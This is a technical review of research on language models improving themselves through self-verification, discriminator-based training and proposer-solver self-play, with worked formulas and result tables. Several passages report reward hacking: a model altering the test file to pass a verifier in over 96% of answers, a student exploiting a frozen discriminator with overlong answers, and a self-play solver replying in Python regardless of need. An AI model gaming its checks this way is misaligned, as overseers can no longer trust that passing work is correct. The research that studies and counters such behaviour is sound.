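In the simplest version, the model accepts or rejects each answer by giving it a weight of 1 or 0. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are right, and accepts 32 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. Of the 56 accepted answers, 57% are right, so the gap is 17 percentage points, and training on them should move accuracy from 40% towards 57%. If the model accepted 60% of right and wrong answers alike, the gap would be zero and training would teach it nothing about which answers are right.

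No information enters from outside. The extra computation only turns an ability the model already had into training examples. The word "verification" is slightly misleading here, because the model evaluates its own output.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in Qwen, Llama and Yi models, using 128 answers to each question. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no gap with nearly all methods of judging, while larger models had a modest positive one. Qwen-2 72B gained between 2.1 and 2.5 points from any one method, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. Measured as a share of the remaining errors, the gap grew with training compute, at least for the more reliable methods.

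The gain from selection depended heavily on the task. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 72B was right 41.5% of the time, and selection added at most 0.3 points. On small sudoku puzzles, it was right 8.8% of the time, and selection added 17 points, nearly tripling its accuracy. A sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, but that only helps a model that can do the check, and Qwen-2 models of 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing.

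The gains also ran out quickly. Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of answering, judging and training with four sizes of Qwen-1.5, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. Some of the smaller models' improvement came from learning to write answers in the expected format, which the team did not count as self-improvement. The answers also became less varied. After training, a model was more likely to be right on a single attempt, but less likely to produce at least one right answer in many attempts.

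### Can a model check its own facts?

A model that doesn't know a fact often has little to check an answer against, which may explain the trivia result. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found an exception in *The Future of Facts*. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight models on sentences that stated them. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed with more training. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the answers much sooner than the ability to recognise them.

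Davidson and colleagues gave the models a plausible wrong answer to reject, while Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers. A model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to reject, because it already favoured those answers over the alternatives. Facts that a model has only half learned may also be too rare in an ordinary trivia test to affect the average.

Davidson and colleagues also found that, after training on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. A system that used such judgements to select its training data could let outdated facts back in.

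### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes these loops more generally as sharpening, which it defines as any process that shifts a model towards responses it already rates highly. The rating, called the self-reward, can be the probability the model gives to a whole response.

Suppose a model answers a question with "12" in 40% of attempts, "15" in 35% and something else in the rest. A fully sharpened model would always answer "12". If 12 is right, accuracy rises from 40% to 100%. If 15 is right, accuracy falls from 35% to zero, and further attempts no longer help. Sharpening raises average accuracy when a model's most common answers are usually right, and it reduces variety either way, which fits what Song and colleagues observed.

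A model doesn't always give the response it considers most probable, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it starts a response with "Let" 60% of the time and then has ten equally likely ways to continue. The other 40% of the time it starts with "Since", and then it continues in the same way 90% of the time. Choosing the likelier token at each step leads to a response with a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%, while the most probable response has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. Finding that response requires a search, and training on the search results lets the model produce it directly.

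Sharpening explains how a model can improve by training only on its own outputs and ratings, and why the improvement stops. Once the model gives its highest-rated response every time, further training on those ratings cannot improve it.

### An exponential approach to a ceiling

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe how fast a loop approaches this end. They track two quantities. U_s is the model's average uncertainty about a response that it samples once, and U_v is its average uncertainty about the best response that it can pick from several samples. Lower values are better. The main assumption is that both fall in proportion to the gap between them:

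rate of change of U_s = −αk(U_s − U_v)

rate of change of U_v = −βk(U_s − U_v)

Here k, α and β are constants to be fitted to an experiment, and α is larger than β, so sampled responses improve faster than selected ones. (The full version has another constant, which can stop the process before the gap closes.) The gap then shrinks exponentially, and both quantities approach the limit

(α × starting U_v − β × starting U_s) / (α − β)

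If U_s starts at 1.0 and U_v at 0.7, with α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and k = 1, the limit is (0.21 − 0.10)/0.2 = 0.55, and the remaining distance to it halves every 3.5 passes through the training data. If the model were better at picking responses at the start, with a U_v of 0.6, the limit would fall to 0.40. Better initial selection therefore improves the final result as well as the speed of progress.

Sun and colleagues report that the curves fit their experiments. They chose the equations to describe the behaviour and did not derive them from how neural networks learn, so a good fit doesn't show that the mechanism is right. A larger problem is that they measure ability by how certain the model is, so a model that becomes completely certain of a wrong answer would count as highly capable. The equations describe a ceiling on certainty, which matches a ceiling on accuracy only as long as the model's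 certainty rises with its accuracy.

### A condition for improvement in each step

A second theory deals with noise. Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, treats each round as a step in a random direction that points, on average, partly towards real improvement. The step is expected to help if

ρ > (ηL/2) × (ρ² + 1/SNR_G + 1/SNR_V)

where ρ measures how well the internal scores point towards true improvement, η is the size of the step, and L limits how sharply performance can curve. SNR_G and SNR_V are signal-to-noise ratios for generating answers and for judging them.

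Suppose ρ = 0.5, ηL = 0.1 and both ratios are 0.2. The right-hand side is 0.05 × (0.25 + 5 + 5) = 0.51, so the condition narrowly fails. If a better judge raises SNR_V to 1, the right-hand side falls to 0.31 and the condition holds. Chojecki uses this to explain why a model that checks its own work tends to stall, since its judgements are about as noisy as its answers. He advises strengthening the judge before the generator. Both kinds of noise count equally in the inequality, but noise in judging is usually easier to reduce, for example by running code or combining several judges.

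The theorem does not fully support this explanation. It gives only a sufficient condition, so a loop that fails it may still improve. Smaller steps also reduce the effect of the noise. Halving η in the example lowers the right-hand side to 0.26 without changing the judge, so progress is slower but still possible. A true ceiling must have another cause, such as ρ falling to zero once the internal scores no longer track the truth, or a systematic error shared by the answers and the judgements. Chojecki discusses both dangers, but the theorem assumes that systematic error is negligible, which is the assumption most likely to be false when a model judges itself.

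### A test against true answers

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured how close training in a closed loop can come to training with true answers. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If A says "B is a knave" and B says "We are both knights", then A must be a knight and B a knave. Each puzzle has exactly one solution. Adding people makes a puzzle harder, since eight people allow 256 combinations of knights and knaves.

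The loop works as follows:

1. The model writes several solutions to each puzzle.
2. The same model judges each solution many times. A solution passes if the share of favourable judgements reaches a threshold and fails if the share of unfavourable ones does. The program discards the rest.
3. Training makes the solutions that passed more likely relative to those that failed.

For comparison, Qi and colleagues replaced the model's judgements with the true answers. In another version, the model revises rejected solutions and trains on the pairs in which the revision was accepted. The table gives accuracy in percent for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, each trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with two to eight.

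| Parameters | Before training | Own judgement | Own judgement with revision | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12 billion | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The 4-billion-parameter model gained nearly 10 points with no outside answers, about 60% of its gain from training on the true answers. Further rounds on the same easy puzzles added less each time, taking it to 43.3% and then 44.1%. A second round on puzzles with four or five people did slightly better, reaching 44.8%, but using true answers in both rounds gave 53.3%. The gap between the two methods grew from 5.9 points after one round to 8.5 after two.

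The 12-billion model came within a point of the result with true answers, which suggests that larger models may need outside answers less. But the procedure using the model's own judgement also included revision, and the published results don't include true answers combined with revision. Each score in the "own judgement" column is also the best from four thresholds, and choosing the best threshold requires true answers.

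When the 4-billion-parameter model was trained on a mixed schedule, with its own judgements for the easy puzzles and true answers only for the harder ones, it reached 53.3%, the same as with true answers throughout. Self-training may therefore reduce the number of labels needed even where it can't replace them all.

Qi and colleagues found that training improved accuracy on a single attempt but hardly changed the chance of at least one right solution in 32 attempts. As the sharpening account predicts, the model mostly learned to give solutions it could already find. Gains were smaller with a broad set of mathematics and science questions, many of which have no answer that a program can check. After training on 20,000 of these, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on one mathematics test and fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on an easier one.

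### What would raise the ceiling

A better judge raises the limit on improvement most directly. When Song and colleagues had one model judge another's answers, the gap grew with the judge's ability and shrank with the ability of the model being judged. A stronger model can therefore help a weaker one improve, but the strongest model available has no stronger model to judge its answers.

Outside data also help. Sun and colleagues found that when the supply is limited, using the data early or late in a loop makes little difference to the final result. For image generators, *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) lists three kinds of outside information that earlier studies had shown to prevent decline: fresh real images, guidance during generation, and a verifier that selects among the outputs.

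A verifier removes the problem of shared mistakes, but the model still has to find a right answer occasionally. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 128 attempts will include at least one success 72% of the time. If the chance is 0.01%, that falls to 1.3%, and even a perfect verifier will usually have nothing to accept. Success on easier problems can help the model solve harder ones, which is one reason to let it choose its own problems, as the self-play systems in the next section do.

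Tools can supply answers as well as check them. In *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026), a language model writes small programs that simulate causes and effects. Running a program shows what would have happened if, say, a patient had received a different drug, and the result becomes the label for a training question. A model improved at such questions by training on simulators it had written, though the researchers tested only one round of this training.

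These labels are certain to be right for the simulated world, but that world may not resemble the real one. Astorga and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter model to turn a standard stroke-severity scale into a program. It succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts when it built the program step by step, and in 20 when it wrote the whole program at once. To count the successes, the researchers needed a correct version of the program, which GPT-5 wrote and they checked by hand.

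## Language models trained against a discriminator

A model that learns by judging its own answers soon stops improving, and many tasks have no verifier. Another option is to have a discriminator judge the answers. It learns what to look for from examples written by people or a stronger model, and it can keep learning as the model it judges improves. Since 2024, several groups have trained language models this way.

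### The discriminator's score as a reward

The approach began with programs that learn to act. Suppose someone wants a program to drive like an expert but cannot write down a formula for good driving. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained a discriminator to tell an expert's actions from the program's, and used the discriminator's output as the program's reward. One common formula, given in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), is

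reward = −ln(1 − D)

where D is the discriminator's probability that the expert took this action in this situation. An action with D = 0.9 earns 2.30, and one with D = 0.1 earns 0.11. The program acts, the discriminator trains on the new actions, reinforcement learning makes the well-rewarded actions more likely, and the cycle repeats.

Ho and Ermon's programs almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0. The expert's demonstrations replaced a reward formula, but they also set the target. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the adversarial game reaches equilibrium when the discriminator outputs 0.5 in every case, as in the original GAN.

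### Why words stopped the early text GANs

An image generator learns from how the discriminator's score changes when pixel values change slightly. But a language model picks each word from a fixed list and cannot move "parked" 1% of the way towards "landed", so the score has no gradient that training could pass back to the generator.

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it needs only the score. Most recent systems use a method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the program compares each score with the group's average:

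advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes every word of the first answer more likely and every word of the last one less likely.

A language model gets much less information from the discriminator than an image generator does, because it receives one score for a whole answer instead of a direction for every pixel. SeqGAN, a text generator from 2017, already learned from such scores, and the adversarial version of ELECTRA did worse than the ordinary one partly because reinforcement learning was inefficient. The newer systems probably do better because they start from models that already write fluently, so the discriminator has something subtler to detect than broken sentences.

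### SPIN: preferring the example to its own answer

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, avoided reinforcement learning by having one model play both parts. Their method, SPIN, starts with a model that has already been through fine-tuning on human-written answers. In each round, the model answers the same prompts again, and the program pairs each new answer with the human one. Training then adjusts a copy of the model to prefer the human answer, and the copy replaces the original for the next round. The loss for a pair is

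loss = log(1 + e^(−t))

t = λ × [log(p_new(human) / p_old(human)) − log(p_new(own) / p_old(own))]

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the old and new models give to an answer, and λ controls how far the new model may move from the old one. At the start of a round the two models are identical, so t = 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the human answer and halves that of the model's own, then with λ = 1 the loss falls to 0.22.

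*NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a training toolkit, points out that this is the same loss as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has picked the better one. SPIN does not need these choices because it assumes that the human-written answer is always better.

Chen and colleagues proved that the process stops only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones. At that point nothing distinguishes the two answers in a pair, so t averages zero whatever preference the new model learns. Because the loss curve bends upwards, the average loss then cannot fall below log 2, which the model already achieves by staying as it is. If the distributions still differ, some answers are more common among the human examples than in the model's output, and making those more likely reduces the loss. The human examples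 therefore determine where training ends, provided that the network is flexible enough to match their distribution.

Training with SPIN on 50,000 prompts raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on a group of standard tests from 58.1 to 63.2, and its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, from 5.94 to 6.78. After one round, the model matched one trained by DPO on 62,000 additional comparisons, and after later rounds it scored higher. Further ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples either brought no improvement or made the model worse, so the gain came from the method and not from extra training time.

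SPIN needs no new labels, but it needs an example answer for every prompt. In this experiment, the answers used as "human" data came from UltraChat, a collection of conversations generated by ChatGPT, a stronger model than the one being trained.

### Copying a stronger model

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the output of a large one, the teacher. It works best when the student has access to the probabilities the teacher gives each word, but companies often provide only the finished text. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used a discriminator to help the student learn more from that text. They collected about 200,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat and trained the discriminator to score the teacher's answer to a prompt above the student's. The student then learned by GRPO to raise its scores.

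GPT-4o graded the results. A student with 7 billion parameters scored 48.7 at first, 49.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, and 50.8 after adversarial training. The adversarial training began with a stage of ordinary fine-tuning, and the score was 49.7 without that stage. Ye and colleagues explain that skipping it made the student too easy for the discriminator to tell from the teacher, so the discriminator could not give useful feedback.

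They also tested whether the discriminator has to keep learning. When they trained it first and then froze it, the student learned to exploit a weakness in it within about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's averaged 329. The student could keep exploiting the weakness because the frozen discriminator could not learn to correct it. This did not happen over thousands of steps when the discriminator trained alongside the student.

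Nobody had to label or rank anything for this training. People contributed through the prompts, which came from real users, and through everything that went into GPT-5-Chat.

Training a network to recognise which model wrote an answer requires no human labels, and it can also prepare the network to judge answers more generally. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) had many language models answer the same prompts and trained a network to recognise whether two answers came from the same model. They then tuned it on a small set of answers that people had ranked. The network predicted preferences between pieces of creative writing with 85.5% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for the best earlier judges. It scores each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, which a person or a strong model still has to write.

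### Expert answers without a checker

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) examines whether a discriminator could replace the verifier in training a model to reason. A single model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it reasons about that answer and an expert's, without being told which is which, then picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns 1 point when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and the critic earns 1 point when it correctly identifies the expert's answer.

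If the critic declares a tie, it and the policy each earn a partial reward. When a tie is worth 0.55 points, the critic should declare one whenever its best guess has less than a 55% chance of being right. Without this option, the critic would have to guess once the policy was as good as the expert, and the policy's rewards would be random.

The table gives accuracy in percent. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a broad collection of mathematics problems.

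| Task | Parameters | Before training | Fine-tuning on expert answers | Adversarial training | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath | 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath | 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath | 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

The critic nearly matched the verifier on Countdown, where checking an answer takes simple arithmetic. On DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as solving the problem, it achieved 55% to 60% of the verifier's gain.

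This method still needs labels, but it doesn't need a program to check the model's answers. In mathematics, an expert's answer is a label, and researchers can usually build a verifier by comparing the model's final answer with it. The method is more useful for tasks like poetry, where good examples exist but no program can mark a new attempt. GPT-5 rated the 7-billion-parameter model's poem above the expert's 25% of the time after training with this method, compared with 5.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

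### Scoring reasoning in slices

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives no credit for a long solution with one slip near the end. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, cut each solution into slices of roughly 320 tokens at natural breaks. A discriminator, itself a small language model, marks each slice as sound or unsound, and the model that wrote the solution earns

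reward = 1 if the final answer is right (otherwise 0) + share of slices marked sound

A wrong answer with six sound slices out of eight scores 0.75, and a right answer with four out of eight scores 1.5. Training can therefore favour the better attempts even when every attempt at a problem fails.

The discriminator trains at the same time as the model, with two rewards of its own. The first, as in a GAN, is for telling the model's slices from slices of reference solutions. The second is for giving marks that agree with whether the final answer was right. The table shows how much each part added for a 7-billion-parameter model on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

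| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| With a fixed discriminator | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| With a discriminator trained on agreement with final answers | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| With a discriminator trained on the GAN reward | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| With both | 61.3 | 44.3 |

The paper's headline gain of 7.3 points on AIME 2024 is relative to the starting model. The gain over ordinary reinforcement learning is 5.0 points, of which 2.3 came from a fixed discriminator without adversarial training. Adding the GAN reward to the other reward raised the score by 1.9 points. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 5 points is one and a half problems, although Liu and colleagues averaged over 30 runs to reduce the noise.

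This system relied on a good deal of outside judgment. The training uses known final answers both to reward the model directly and to train the discriminator. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, supplied the reference solutions, and OpenAI's o4-mini marked slices from a tenth of the training set to train the discriminator.

Liu and colleagues also tried training without final answers. They stopped each solution after three slices and used only the discriminator's marks as the reward. The model reached 57.7% on AIME 2024 after 6 hours of training, compared with 56.3% after 16 hours of ordinary reinforcement learning. The result is promising for subjects such as mathematical proof, where a final answer may not exist, but the discriminator's standard still came from the two stronger models.

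### Right answers that also look human

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, kept the verifier and used the discriminator for what a verifier misses. Their reward is a product:

reward = (1 if the answer passes the verifier, otherwise 0) × D

where D is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the answer. A failed answer earns nothing however human it looks.

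In one experiment, a model repaired faulty programs, with a set of tests as the verifier. The new method raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the tests alone. It produced small corrections like those human programmers make, whereas a model trained only on the tests tended to rewrite the whole program, despite instructions not to.

With the discriminator alone, the repairs were small but no more accurate than before. The critic used by Cai and colleagues did raise accuracy without a verifier, probably because it reasons before it decides and compares each answer with the expert's answer to the same question. On DeepMath, removing the reasoning cut the small model's accuracy from 41.3% to 35.9%, and removing the comparison cut it to 36.9%, both close to the 35.7% from ordinary fine-tuning. A discriminator that simply classifies one answer at a time learns style much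 more easily than correctness.

Another experiment used a verifier that the model could cheat. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle and return its solution together with the file that tested it, so it could pass by altering the test. When trained with the verifier alone, the model cheated in over 96% of its answers. Adding the discriminator reduced this to about 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. The examples came from o4-mini, which had cheated in a tenth of them.

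As a cheat spreads, the discriminator can detect it more easily. If half of the model's passing answers cheat but only 10% of the examples do, the best discriminator gives a cheating answer a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and an honest one 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. In training, cheating began to spread around the 30th step, then fell almost to zero. Damani and colleagues warn that this depends on most of the examples showing the desired behaviour.

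### Keeping old answers to stop the cycling

These systems inherit the GAN's tendency to cycle. Cai and colleagues saw the policy rotate through a fixed set of tricks, returning to each one after the critic had forgotten it. SimGAN solved the same problem with images of eyes by training the discriminator on old images as well as new ones, and the language-model versions have adopted that remedy. *Escaping the Verifier* draws half of the critic's comparisons from a store of all the policy's past answers. Without the store, the small model's accuracy on DeepMath was 35.4%, the lowest of any version tested.

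Damani and colleagues keep two stores, one with the latest answers that passed the verifier and one with a random sample of all such answers since training began. The discriminator trains on equal numbers from both. It stops training whenever it classifies at least 80% of the newest answers correctly, so that it does not get too far ahead of the model.

They also found that a discriminator given whole stories relied heavily on length, which made the model's stories swing between long and short. Giving it summaries of plot, style and tone made training steadier, though someone then has to decide what the summary should contain. They say their measures reduced the instability but did not eliminate it. Cai and colleagues likewise report that rewards kept oscillating in poetry, while training on the two mathematical tasks was stable.

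Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) tested the use of old answers most directly in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. They repeated the distillation from GPT-5-Chat but replaced half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training, which kept the amount of computation the same. The students improved by a further 1 to 2 percentage points, and the discriminator did worse than guessing on the student's latest answers only once, down from six times.

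### Whether a model can pass its source

Ma and colleagues also worked out what a perfect discriminator would reward when it trains on the student's current answers:

reward = log(teacher's probability of the answer / student's probability of the answer) + constant

Suppose the teacher gives one kind of answer 80% of the time and the student gives it 20% of the time. The reward for that answer is log 4, or 1.39, above the constant, and the reward for the alternative is 1.39 below it. Once the student also gives the first answer 80% of the time, both answers get the same reward and the student can learn nothing more from it. The original GAN and SPIN also have a faithful copy as their end point.

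One of Ye and colleagues' results appears to contradict this. Their 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1, slightly above the 51.7 of its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. But before any distillation the student had already scored 50.0, and on one of the other test sets it was 0.1 points ahead of the teacher, so the scale hardly separates the two models. The trained student's answers were also a third longer than the teacher's, and language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers. Ye and colleagues had people compare the student with its earlier versions, but not with GPT-5-Chat.

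A student might still beat its teacher without new information by sharpening, which means always giving the teacher's most common answer, if that answer is usually right. Reinforcement learning may push students toward sharpening. In a toy experiment by Ye and colleagues, a student too simple to copy everything its teacher did concentrated on the outputs it could produce. It would do better than the teacher only if those outputs were the good ones.

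A verifier rewards a right answer whether or not any example contains it, so the models of Liu and colleagues and of Damani and colleagues could, in principle, solve problems that their sources could not. Neither study demonstrates this. Damani and colleagues' story-writing model, which had a language model in place of a verifier, won 22% of its comparisons with human stories, where 50% would be parity. Their bug-fixing model repaired 65% of its test programs, all of which people had already repaired.

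## Self-play experiments in which models set their own problems

Training with a verifier still requires someone to supply the problems, and in self-play for language models, the model supplies them itself. A proposer writes problems, a solver answers them, and reinforcement learning trains both. As the solver improves, it needs harder problems, which may improve it further, so in principle the process could continue for a long time without new data from people.

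AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the main precedent. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and beat the strongest earlier programs at all three games. Its opponent improved whenever it did, so it always had games worth learning from.

Board games make self-play easier in two ways. The rules settle the result of every game, so the program never trains on a win that was really a loss. Every game also has the same starting position and the same aim, so self-play is practice at the task itself. A language model that sets its own mathematics problems has neither advantage. It needs some way to determine which answers are right, and it could train on problems that don't help it with anything else.

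### Rewarding the right difficulty

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts GANs as a form of self-play, but a GAN's generator is rewarded for resembling real data, while a proposer is rewarded for setting problems of the right difficulty, which depends on how often the solver succeeds. A GAN has nothing left to learn once it has copied its data. A proposer can always look for harder problems, but it has no real data to keep them sensible.

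A proposer that earned a reward for every failure would soon write impossible problems. Absolute Zero avoids this with the rule

proposer's reward = 1 − solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds

A simplified training round works like this:

1. The proposer writes a short program and an input for it. Python runs the program and records the output.
2. The solver reads the program and the input and predicts the output eight times. Three predictions are right.
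3. The success rate is 3/8, or 0.375, so the proposer earns 0.625. It would have earned 0.875 for a problem with one success, and nothing for a problem with none or eight.
4. Each right prediction earns 1 and each wrong one earns 0. The average is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484, so under GRPO a right prediction has an advantage of 1.29 and a wrong one −0.77.
5. Training makes the right predictions more likely, along with the reasoning that led to them. It also makes the proposer more likely to write problems like the ones that earned most.

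(Absolute Zero gives wrong answers −0.5 and compares rewards across a whole batch, so its exact numbers differ.)

Without Python, the system has to guess which of the eight answers is right. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the most common answer as the label. If three answers are right and the five wrong ones are all different, the right answer is the most common and the solver learns it. But if four of the wrong answers agree, their answer becomes the label, so those four get a reward of 1 and the three right ones get 0.

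The proposer's reward in R-Zero is

1 − 2 × |share of answers that match the label − 1/2|

This gives a reward of 0.75 when the vote is right and 1, the maximum, when it is wrong. The proposer cannot distinguish usefully hard problems from ones that mislead the solver.

### Four systems and their gains

Two other systems judge answers differently. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) used majority votes for arithmetic and algebra, and for programming they had the proposer write five tests with each problem. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) worked with open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. They scored the replies with a reward model, a network trained to predict which replies people would prefer.

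| System | Starting model | What decides correctness | Gain | When progress stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | Python | 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics | Still improving after 200 steps |
| R-Zero | Qwen3, 4 billion | Majority vote | 42.6 to 49.1 on mathematics | After round 3 |
| Self-Questioning | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Majority vote | 79.1 to 94.8 on multiplication, 44.0 to 60.0 on equations | Not reported |
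| Language Self-Play | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Reward model | Beat the starting model in 40.6% of comparisons, against 33.3% for an equal match | Not reported |

Absolute Zero began with a single program that returned its input unchanged. The model then wrote three kinds of problem: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program that fits a set of examples. Its average mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although none of these were mathematics problems. Larger models improved more, gaining 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

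Zhao and colleagues report that their model scored 50.4, beating models trained on tens of thousands of human-curated problems. The best of those scored 48.6, but it started from the general version of Qwen2.5, while Zhao's model started from a version specialised in code. Starting from the general version, Absolute Zero scored 46.8. Training on self-set problems was therefore competitive with training on curated ones in this test, but the choice of starting model could account for the lead.

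Training the proposer also added little. When the researchers trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its instructions, the average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' model reached 93.4% on multiplication when the proposer wasn't trained, compared with 94.8% in the full system. In both cases, most of the benefit came from practising on fresh problems.

As a check, Chen and colleagues also trained a solver with a reward for writing its answer in the expected format, whether or not the answer was right. This alone raised the score on equations from 44.0% to 55.3%, about 70% of the full gain. On multiplication it accounted for less than a quarter of the gain. Each of their scores is the highest reached on the test problems during 100 training steps, so the gains are probably a little overstated.

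One sample problem shows how a vote can go wrong. After 20 steps the proposer wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which comes to about 235.69. The solver worked out the division as 3.69, kept only the 3, and answered 235. If most attempts dropped the fraction in the same way, training would reward the mistake.

In Language Self-Play the proposer's reward is the negative of the solver's, which makes the game closer to a GAN's. Training sometimes degenerated. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not code helped, much as the student in the distillation experiments exploited a frozen discriminator. Kuba and colleagues added a score for the quality of the request and the reply, which the starting model assigned using a seven-point checklist. They say that training could then continue more or less indefinitely, but this means only that it stayed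 stable. By the 1,000th step, the proposer's requests included one for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on one small scuba tank.

A model trained in the ordinary way on a public set of requests won 40.9% of its comparisons, about the same as the 40.6% for self-play. Self-play replaced the public requests with ones the model generated, but both methods relied on the same external reward model to judge quality.

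Researchers have since extended the proposer-solver loop. *VisPlay* (2026) applies it to questions about images and reports gains for three models, and *Agent0* lets the models use tools. *G-Zero* (2026) is another attempt to apply the loop to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role.

### Labels that get worse as problems get harder

R-Zero is the clearest example of what happens when the loop keeps running with no outside check. In each round, the proposer writes 8,000 questions and the solver answers each one ten times. The program keeps a question only if three to seven of the ten answers match the most common answer, then trains the solver on those questions. The table gives average percentage scores on mathematics tests.

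| Parameters | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Labels that were right (4 billion) | – | 71.0 | 56.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 |

The first round brought most of the improvement at every size. Larger models kept improving for longer, but models of all three sizes eventually got worse. On the project page for *R-Zero*, the score of an 8-billion-parameter model was still rising after three rounds, from 49.2 to 53.4, 53.8 and 54.7, but the page gives no score for a fourth round.

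The last row of the table uses Google's Gemini as the answer key. A separate check with GPT-4o gave higher accuracy figures, which fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The method itself causes some decline, because the proposer gets the highest reward when the solver's answers are evenly split, and as the problems get harder, the most common answer is less often right. Huang told VentureBeat that this was a fundamental problem for self-evolving systems.

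Even as a closed loop, R-Zero did about as well as training the same model on a set of labelled mathematics problems, slightly better in one published comparison and slightly worse in another. Training on the labelled problems after self-play gave up to 2.35 points more than training on them alone. Self-play can therefore add to what a fixed set of labels achieves, even if it stalls when used alone.

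### A filter on the problems

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of which problems enter training matters more than using a better reward to address bad labels. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs the model had written, and varied three parts of the system.

The solver was rewarded either for matching Python's output or for agreement among its own answers. Under the agreement rule, the solver answered 16 times and each answer earned the share of answers that matched it, so four matching answers earned 4/16 each. The proposer's reward depended on how often the solver failed, judged against either Python's output or the proposer's own answer. The filter, when on, admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

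A repeat of the experiment used an artificial language of 15 operations, in which every valid expression gives exactly one whole number. The table shows the share of test problems answered correctly in each of seven configurations.

| Proposer's answer key | Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
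| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own answer | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own answer | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
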